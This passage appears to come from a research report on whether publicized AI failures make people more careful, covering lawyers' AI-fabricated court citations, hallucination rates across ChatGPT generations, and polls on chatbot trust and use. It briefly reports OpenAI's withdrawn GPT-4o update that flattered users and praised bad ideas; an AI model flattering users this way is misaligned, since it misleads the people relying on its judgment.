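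Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to check, as were those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took each wrong answer from the most common misleading search results. For example, the chatbot might claim that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognize themselves in a mirror, and a quick search could seem to confirm it, since the elephant study is more famous than the earlier one on dolphins. Checking a closing time or a court citation should work better.

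People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but a given person did no better on the questions where they consulted more of them. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of people who consult other tools. People more familiar with AI terms and tools gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong, even though familiarity did not predict more checking. They may have been better at judging what they found.

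Less trusting people were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but less likely to when it was right. Over all six questions, these effects canceled out, and trust made no significant difference to accuracy.

These are correlations, and the researchers measured trust only after the questions, so some people may have trusted the chatbot less because they had checked its answers and found them wrong. One participant gave this as a reason for distrust, writing that chatbots "were mostly wrong." The participants had agreed to install tracking software and had a web search button next to every question, so they may have checked more than people normally do.

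Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in this experiment, so distrust could help as often as it hurt. Real chatbots are wrong much less often. Suppose a scandal makes someone reject an extra 20% of answers, right and wrong alike. If 50 answers in 100 are wrong, that person avoids 10 errors and loses 10 correct answers. If 10 in 100 are wrong, they avoid 2 errors and lose 18 correct answers. As chatbots improve, lower trust does more harm unless it leads people to use checks that separate right answers from wrong ones.

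## Lawyers after the first fabricated citations

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the story of the six invented cases would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called this naive. By then a database of similar cases had 116 entries from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

If a publicized AI failure makes any group of users lastingly more careful, it should be lawyers. They had a famous warning, they risk professional penalties, and they can usually check whether a case exists with a single search.

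The warning came from *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, only partly for carelessness. According to the legal data company Vaquill, he also found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

The judge attached one of the invented opinions to the order, with a watermark warning against citing it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis at first included the text of the fake opinion and added links to the cases it cited, which led to other fake cases. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* at least 265 times, but only one had cited the invented opinion, in a ruling that disciplined another lawyer.

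But new fabricated citations soon appeared in other filings. In February 2024, the legal technology news site LawNext (2024) reported two more incidents in one week and remarked that most lawyers should have gotten the message after so much publicity.

### The count of court cases

The figures people usually cite come from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He lists decisions in which a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve fake citations, but some involve false quotations or misdescribed cases.

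The table shows the US entries by year. The totals, and the lawyer counts for 2025 and 2026, come from Langham's (2026) article for the Maryland State Bar Association, *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. The lawyer counts for 2023 and 2024 are Vaquill's, from the database's download file.

| Year | US entries | Involving lawyers | Lawyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
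| 2023 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 | 38% |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 | 40% |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 256 | 38% |

Nearly all the other entries involve people representing themselves. The database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an *ABA Journal* interview with Charlotin. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Lawyers seem to account for a smaller share of cases in Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate collection of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents, attributes 64% to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

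The lawyers' share of entries, in the last column of the table, may be more informative than the totals. People who represent themselves are less likely to have heard of *Mata*, and most can't search the commercial databases. If the case had made lawyers more careful than other people, their share should have fallen, but it stayed between 36% and 40%. This is only weak evidence against learning, because the numbers for the first two years are tiny. Lawyers may also have taken up AI faster than other people, which would hide a gain in care.

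### Why the count can't settle the question

Suppose people file 1,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 5% contain a fabrication. A few years later they file 50,000, and 1% do. The number of filings with fabrications has risen from 50 to 500, although users have become five times more careful.

The number of recorded cases can rise even faster, because courts don't catch every fabrication and may get better at catching them. The table adds that effect and a second scenario in which users learned nothing.

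| | First year | Later, if users learned | Later, if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with a fabrication | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Filings with a fabrication | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Share of those that courts catch | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded cases | 10 | 400 | 400 |

Recorded cases increase 40-fold in both histories, close to the actual US increase of about 48-fold between 2023 and 2025. To tell the two histories apart, we would need to know how many filings involved AI, which nobody has counted.

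Judges sometimes infer from the number of cases that sanctions don't deter lawyers. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Court Turns Up the Heat on Attorneys Using ChatGPT for Research* quotes a 2025 order in which a federal judge in Alabama reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment worked, there would be fewer cases to cite. The judge may be right that the usual fines are too small. But if AI use grew fast enough, the number of cases could have grown even though fines deterred most lawyers who knew about them.

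### Looking for a denominator

The broadest comparison is in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) by Clio, a company that sells legal software. It compares about 955 documented US cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Clio notes that the first number omits fabrications nobody caught, and that the second includes cases in which nobody used AI. The comparison shows that judges will rarely see an invented citation, but not how often lawyers who draft with a chatbot file one.

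Growth in the number of lawsuits explains little of the increase. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings. After ChatGPT's release, the average number of cases brought by people without lawyers rose 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while cases brought through lawyers fell 3%. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that between fiscal years 2019 and 2025, cases brought without lawyers rose 62% and those brought through lawyers fell 3%.

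Recorded incidents involving lawyers therefore rose from 4 to 208 in two years, while their federal caseload did not grow to match. Either lawyers used AI in many more of their cases, or they missed more of its errors, or courts caught more of the errors.

Cohen-Sasson also measures AI use indirectly among people without lawyers. The measure combines three features of AI-written prose, such as unusually even sentence lengths, and compares complaints from before and after ChatGPT's release. In the two categories of case that the study examined closely, the share of complaints with a strong AI style rose by 13.9 percentage points among those written without a court's standard form. The share rose along with ChatGPT's user numbers, which makes the measure more believable, though the measure can't prove that any particular person used AI.

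Those AI-style complaints contained about six legal citations per thousand words, compared with four in complaints from before ChatGPT, so more citations could be wrong. The people who filed them were also more likely to be new to court, with 79% making their first appearance in the sample, compared with 70% of the other plaintiffs. Someone filing a first lawsuit has had no chance to learn from an earlier warning. The steady arrival of newcomers may therefore explain part of the rising count, even if people who had already learned to be careful remained so.

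There is less evidence on lawyers' AI use. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Such surveys count people rather than filings, so a lawyer who goes from one AI-assisted brief a year to one a week doesn't change the result.

Detection has clearly improved, though nobody knows by how much. Charlotin began the database only in April 2025, so the entries for 2023 and 2024 depend on decisions that people could still find later. Opposing lawyers now have more reason to look for fakes. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that they have learned to ask for compensation for time spent on fake citations, and in one Illinois case a court ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500. Courts have also begun to blame opposing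 lawyers who fail to notice the fakes, according to an *ABA Journal* report that Currier (2026) quotes. Free software can also check citations in bulk. All of this would push the count up even if lawyers' habits had stayed the same.

### How often the models invent cases

A lawyer who never checks anything will file fewer fabrications if the chatbot invents fewer. To measure how often ChatGPT invents citations, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026, *Who Checks the Citations?*) ran a controlled test that gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of it, each the default free version of its time. They modeled the tasks on documents in which courts had found fabrications, then looked up more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases.

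The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These are minimum figures because the test did not count real cases cited for points they don't support.

If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at a fabrication rate of 1.23%, and a 74% chance at 6.57%. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

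These results make the court figures harder to interpret. The error rate per citation fell about twentyfold between GPT-3.5 and the best GPT-4o, so lawyers could have filed far fewer fabricated citations per brief without checking any more carefully. The later increase in the error rate may have added to the number of cases, but GPT-5.1 came out too late in 2025 to explain that year's surge.

The strongest recent models may have nearly stopped inventing sources. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested how well 33 models could cite Thai statutes from memory. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none, while some small open models invented up to 24%. The result may not fully carry over to American briefs, because the legal system is different and statutes are probably easier to recall than individual court cases.

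In a November 2026 interview, Charlotin reported 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue." If that is right, the decline is good news for courts but no evidence that lawyers have become more careful, since better tools would reduce the number of cases even if lawyers were as careless as before.

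The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin often finds decisions months after courts issue them. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Law reported 712 decisions in the database. Figures in *Commit or Abstain?*, a paper from October 2026, imply that the database by then contained 939 decisions from before 2026, about a quarter of which had been missing at the end of 2025. The number of US entries from 2026 that involve lawyers also rose from 256 in late July to Vaquill's count of 361 in mid-October, slightly faster than in the first seven months. Some of these additions must be older decisions, but they suggest that the counts for recent quarters will grow.

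Better models can also make subtle errors in place of obvious ones. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes made unnecessary concessions or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. A lawyer who learned from *Mata* to check that every case exists could still miss these errors, because the cases are real. The Berlin students had the same trouble when they trained on missed alarms and then encountered a wrong diagnosis.

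### Lawyers caught more than once

Following individual lawyers avoids some of these problems, because a lawyer whom a court has already caught certainly knows about the risk. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn reviewed 114 US cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case. Four appeared in two cases each, and the fifth appeared in four within 30 days.

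If the other cases each involved a different lawyer, about one in twenty of those caught once was caught again. That rate is far higher than for lawyers in general, since the United States has more than a million lawyers and these cases involved little more than a hundred. But people who had been careless with AI once were already more likely than average to be careless again, and courts may watch them more closely. To tell whether getting caught made them more careful, we would need to know how often the same lawyers would have filed fabrications if nobody had caught them, which no one can observe. The four cases in 30 days may not be relapses, because the lawyer could have filed all four documents before the first court objected.

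Two other cases are clearer relapses. *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a news article from May 2026, describes a lawyer sanctioned by the Alabama Supreme Court that April. After learning that one filing cited a made-up precedent, the lawyer promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group submitted a corrected brief after being caught citing fake cases, and the corrected version contained more of them.

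Fading caution can't explain these two examples, because the lawyers repeated the error while they were still dealing with the first one. They probably strongly wanted to avoid another fake citation, but they seem to have lacked a different way of working and may have used the same tool again to fix its mistakes.

Other lawyers switch tools instead of changing their habits. 404 Media quotes a court's account of a lawyer who took courses on AI after citing invented cases and kept using AI products, having been assured that these would not invent cases. The lawyer may also have started checking citations, but the account doesn't mention it. Trusting the assurance would be risky. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which research tools built for lawyers hallucinated 17–33% of the time. Newer versions are probably better, but Vaquill notes that a federal appeals court dealt with errors from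 one such tool in April 2026.

### Firms that already had a policy

Lawyers can still file false citations when their firm has an AI policy, which ought to work like a booster because it repeats the lesson and gives instructions. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal court in Alabama found five false citations in two motions from Butler Snow, a large law firm. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that the judge pointed to the firm's repeated internal warnings, controls and policies on AI.

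The partner who added the citations told the court about first using ChatGPT for personal questions about diet, family trips and colleges for a son. The partner then used it for work, starting with background research on a witness and a survey of prison policies. In May 2025 the partner asked it for cases to support two arguments and did not look up the cases it gave. The partner knew about the firm's restrictions and admitted breaking them.

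This is one person's account, given to a judge about to decide on a punishment. Still, it closely matches what one would expect if caution fades. Despite the firm's warnings, trust gained on easy tasks, where errors did no visible harm, carried over to a task where the tool was much less reliable.

The second lawyer, who signed and filed the motions, could have caught the error. That lawyer reviewed the partner's changes for grammar and typos, but said it wasn't normal practice to check citations added by a supervisor, and didn't know these had come from ChatGPT. Even a lawyer who is careful with AI can pass on its errors, because a citation from a senior colleague doesn't look like AI output.

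In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, apologized for AI hallucinations in a bankruptcy filing. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that opposing lawyers found the errors, and that the firm said its policies and training requirements were designed to prevent such errors. Mukunda (2026) notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* that a second stage of review had also failed.

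These two incidents show that policies can fail, but not that they usually do. When a policy works, somebody deletes a fake citation before filing and no court hears about it. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Larger firms may benefit from their policies, staff and paid databases, but the figure could also reflect how many American firms are small. Without knowing how much AI-assisted work each kind of firm files, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better checking.

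### What the lawyers had known

Pfefferkorn found that in many of the 114 cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can give inaccurate results. Those lawyers had not learned the lesson of *Mata*, so its effect could not have faded for them.

We should treat such statements with some suspicion, because lawyers facing sanctions have a strong reason to plead ignorance rather than admit laziness. That excuse has also become less believable. Bloomberg Law observes that lawyers in the early cases could plausibly say they didn't know AI made things up, and that judges have since become more willing to impose larger fines.

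A lawyer who admits to having known better is more credible, because the admission makes them look worse. The Butler Snow partner admitted to knowing the rules. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for not checking AI-generated citations carefully, an excuse that makes little sense for someone who didn't know they had to check. So at least some lawyers doubted the tool, or knew they should, and used its answer anyway.

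Some people in these cases never learned that chatbots invent citations, some knew and didn't check, and some relied on a colleague who hadn't checked. The database records which party was responsible but not what that party knew beforehand, so nobody can say how common each kind of failure is or whether the mix has changed since 2023. If a growing share of the lawyers had known about the risk, that would be the best sign in these records that caution is fading.

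### What the cases rule out

The court cases show that one famous failure, even backed by penalties, did not make the legal profession immune to that failure. The error in *Mata* was about as easy to check for as any chatbot error can be, and hundreds of lawyers have since repeated it. The cases also show that at least some of those lawyers had already heard about the problem.

They only partly fit the third view's prediction of ever weaker reactions, because the largest penalties have grown. Vaquill's highest figure for a US case involving a lawyer is $110,204, including the other side's costs, compared with $5,000 in *Mata*. But typical cases may be getting milder treatment. Based on Langham's figures, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of the US cases from 2025 and 9% of those from the first seven months of 2026. Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% to 3% of cases. The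 proportion of lawyers to self-represented people hardly changed, so it can't explain the drop. However, some sanctions for 2026 were surely still to come, and judges who issue routine warnings may be overworked rather than tolerant.

It is unclear whether lawyers who use AI today check its citations more often than those who used it in 2023. The number of fabricated-citation cases could fit a large improvement, no improvement, or a decline partly hidden by better models. Researchers could narrow this down by randomly sampling filings from each year and looking up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. That would remove the effect of better detection, but not the effect of better models.

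Courts see only the invented citations that lawyers fail to catch. If law firms kept the AI's drafts, researchers could count the invented citations in each draft and how many remained in the filed brief. The difference would show how many the lawyers had caught.

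## The public after publicized chatbot failures

Nobody records the wrong answers that ordinary chatbot users accept the way courts record lawyers' mistakes. The evidence about these users comes mostly from opinion polls, which show how many people use AI and how many say they trust it. Both numbers are hard to connect to a particular failure, and some of the best-known failures gave users little reason to be more careful.

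### Three failures in the news

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger flying after a grandmother's death that travelers could claim the discounted bereavement fare after their trip. Blanchard and colleagues note that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the company responsible.

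In May 2024, Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the search results. Within about two weeks, people were sharing one that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The advice seems to have come from an old joke on the forum site Reddit.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the chatbot so flattering that it praised bad ideas. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

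The Air Canada ruling may even have given customers less reason to check a chatbot's answers. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to compare one part of the site with another. A reader could conclude that companies will pay for their chatbots' mistakes. The pizza advice was too absurd to help anyone spot a plausible error. Many users may not have seen the flattery as a failure, since their own approval had apparently encouraged it.

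Polls could also miss a short-lived reaction. Suppose a scandal lowers the share of people who trust chatbots by 10 percentage points, and half of the remaining drop disappears every two weeks. After 12 weeks, less than 0.2 points would be left. A typical national poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of around 4 points, so two such polls have to differ by about 6 points before the change can be distinguished from sampling error. A yearly poll can therefore detect lasting caution, but it would probably miss brief doubt like that found by Hoes and colleagues, which had disappeared within a week.

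### Trust and use since 2024

Among the American public, trust in AI and use of it have both risen. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, found that between 2024 and 2026 daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11% of adults, and use of AI-powered search results from 7% to 15%. Confidence in AI-generated information also "improved somewhat," though from a low level. *State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026), which covers the same poll, reports that 9% of adults are extremely or very confident that such information is reliable, while 49% have little or no confidence in it.

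The Pew Research Center has polled adults about AI search summaries, the product that recommended putting glue on pizza. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults see them often, up from 45% in 2025. Among people who have seen them, 58% trust them at least some, up from 53%, according to a summary of the Pew results in the AI newsletter Plainspoke (2026). Both polls came more than a year after the pizza incident, so they can't show whether trust fell at the time, but they do show that by 2025 most people who saw these summaries trusted them at least some.

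Software developers, by contrast, used AI tools more while trusting them less. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

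| Survey | Change in use | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, US adults, 2024 to 2026 | Use chatbots daily: 6% to 11% | Confidence rose somewhat, but 49% have little or none |
| Pew, US adults, 2025 to 2026 | Often see AI search summaries: 45% to 59% | Trust them at least some: 53% to 58%* |
| Stack Overflow, developers, 2024 to 2025 | Use AI tools: 62% to 79% | Trust their accuracy: 43% to 33% |

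*Among people who have seen the summaries.

The fall in trust in Stack Overflow's 2025 results probably had little to do with the flattering update, which OpenAI withdrew about three months before the results were published. The Decoder reports that developers were frustrated by code that was "almost right, but not quite" and that took longer to fix than they expected. Their distrust seems to have come from errors they found in their own work. Developers are more likely than most users to find errors because faulty code often fails when they run it. They are therefore the closest everyday equivalent to the people in the experiments who learned the correct answers. Developers lost trust too, but they kept using AI.

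Most of the increase in developers' reported trust in AI in 2026 probably comes from a new survey question. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% had some level of trust in AI's output, compared with 31% a year earlier. The 2026 question was about when developers trust AI, and the 87% includes the 48% who trust it when they can easily verify the output and the 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. A developer who checks every line might have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing any habits. Only 23% said they trusted AI for many tasks. The share with a favorable view of AI barely changed, from 60% to 62%.

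Our World in Data explains that the question about use also changed, from asking about AI tools in the respondent's "development process" to asking in 2026 which kinds they used at work. The respondents are also not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

Online discussion gives a more continuous record than yearly polls. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) classified 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025. Expressions of trust were slightly more common than expressions of distrust, and the balance shifted around major model releases. Data like these could show how long a scandal affects what people write. However, people who post about AI on Reddit differ from the many who use it without discussing it, and a surge of angry posts wouldn't show that anyone had started checking answers.

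The figures on news are more worrying. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Among those who ever did, 57% said they encountered inaccurate information at least sometimes. This roughly fits the third view, that users tolerate errors they notice. But many of these people may be cautious, because 20% of adults get news from chatbots only rarely, and just 1% prefer chatbots to other sources.

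### Few polls ask about checking

To find out whether failures make people more careful, pollsters would need to ask the same people repeatedly how often they check AI-generated information. AP-NORC asked a related question, about how easy it is to verify that information, and only 20% of adults said it was easy. Some of the rest may check with difficulty, and others may not try.

ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes a poll by the health research organization KFF in which 29% of Americans said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. Their confidence may be misplaced, since people are worst at noticing errors in subjects they don't know well.

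In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16% of developers said they were visiting the site more often to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before. Developers may be checking less, or they may be checking elsewhere or testing the code instead. In a separate survey about learning, Stack Overflow (2026) found that only 1% used AI alone, while 58% used it along with technical documentation. Using both doesn't necessarily mean comparing them, since a developer might read the manual for one problem and ask AI about the next.

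Records of what people click avoid some of the problems of surveys. Lieb (2025) reports in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that in March 2025, ten months after the pizza incident, Google users who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than those who did not. The incident evidently had not taught most people to open the pages behind every summary. Still, someone looking for a boiling point may need only the summary, and searches that produce summaries may differ from those that don't. To measure the incident's effect, researchers would need to know how often the same people clicked on such links before it.

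### Before and after a fatal crash

Polls about self-driving cars come closer to a before-and-after comparison. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The American Automobile Association (AAA) was already asking drivers whether they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that 63% said yes in December 2017 and 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash.

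When AAA asked again in early 2019, about ten months after the crash, 71% of drivers were still afraid, so most of the increase had lasted. Later AAA polls offered "unsure" as an answer, which makes it hard to say whether and when fear returned to its earlier level. At first sight, the 2019 result supports lasting caution better than anything in the chatbot polls.

The crash may not have caused the whole increase. According to Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths*, the poll also followed a fatal crash that month involving a Tesla in its semi-autonomous Autopilot mode. Opinions were also unstable before either crash. In early 2017, 78% of drivers were afraid, and that share fell by 15 points in less than a year. Even after the crashes, it was still below 78%.

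The largest change was among millennials, who had been less afraid than older drivers. MIT Technology Review reports that the share unwilling to ride rose from 49% to 64%, close to the 68% of Generation X and 71% of baby boomers. Publicized failures may alarm people most when they haven't yet thought much about the risk. If so, they should have less effect on chatbot users today, most of whom already know that AI makes mistakes.

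An earlier Tesla crash had a much smaller effect. Fortune (2016) describes two surveys by the consulting firm AlixPartners, taken six weeks apart, before and after the news of a crash in May 2016. Interest in self-driving cars fell by about 3 points. Fortune gives the size of only the second survey, roughly 1,500 people, but if the first was similar, a difference that small could be chance. Awareness of self-driving cars rose by about 10 points, so the crash also introduced many people to them.

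These polls measured feelings about a product that hardly anyone could try. In 2018, most drivers had never ridden in a self-driving car, whereas anyone can try a chatbot again within minutes. A death is also far more frightening than a silly recipe. The lasting fear after the Uber crash therefore fits the hot stove effect and doesn't conflict with the view that caution fades through good experience. People who avoid chatbots may stay wary for a similar reason. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, found that concern about accuracy was among the leading reasons nonusers gave for not using chatbots, behind lack of interest.

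Pollsters could run a better test after the next chatbot failure. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could ask members whether they had heard about the failure and compare their answers from before and after it. This would show whether those who had heard about it changed more than those who hadn't, although people who follow AI news would still differ from those who don't.

### Why use kept rising

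Total chatbot use could grow even if a publicized failure made many people quit. Suppose 40 people in a town of 100 use a chatbot, and a failure makes 5 of them quit for good. If 15 others start using one over the next two years, the number of users still rises from 40 to 50.

Some polls can't show whether people have stopped using chatbots. ABC News, citing Pew, reports that the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Gottfried and colleagues note that the older question asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot. Anyone who had tried one and quit still counted as a user.

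New users probably explain much of the growth. About seven in ten Americans had heard of chatbots in August 2024, compared with nine in ten by early 2026. Many newcomers would have missed the incidents of early 2024 or had no reason to pay attention to them. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found that use of AI for health information grew most among first-time users and people aged 45 and over.

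Another explanation is that the models improved, which gave people who had quit a good reason to return. The polls can't separate this from forgetting, because people who have good evidence of improvement will give the same answers about use as people who have forgotten the failure. To tell the two apart, pollsters could ask people why they came back and what they still check.

Work also gives people a reason to use tools they don't fully trust. The Next Web (2026) reports that 21% of US workers use AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024, though the figures don't show how many were required to. Such a requirement could explain why a developer uses AI more while trusting it less, but it can't explain all of the growth. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in a May 2026 poll that 49% of adults without a job had used a language model in the past week. Among all adults, weekly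 use rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. The withdrawn GPT-4o update came between those two polls, so it did not stop the growth, though it may have slowed it.

Search engines show AI summaries to people who never chose to use AI. The 59% of adults who often see these summaries include some who scroll past them. Eddy suggests that the increase may reflect more summaries, more people noticing them, or both. People can also read a summary without relying on it. For example, someone might read one about a medicine and then check the manufacturer's leaflet.

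### More use without more overreliance

To measure overreliance, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and what users did with them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 10 questions a week. The chatbot gets 10% wrong, and the user accepts 80% of those errors. Two years later, the same person asks 40 questions a week, the chatbot gets 4% wrong, and the user accepts half of those errors.

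| | At first | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a week | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong answers a week | 1 | 1.6 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted a week | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A person could use a chatbot four times as often as before yet accept no more wrong answers, because they have become better at rejecting them. Someone who still asks 10 questions a week but stops checking the answers will rely on the chatbot too much, even though their use hasn't changed.

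Users' descriptions of their own habits are more worrying than the figures on use. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 39% of language model users said they were becoming overly dependent on these systems for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time. These answers suggest that many people put in less effort than they think they should. They don't show how many errors users missed, because someone can take a shortcut and still get the right answer.
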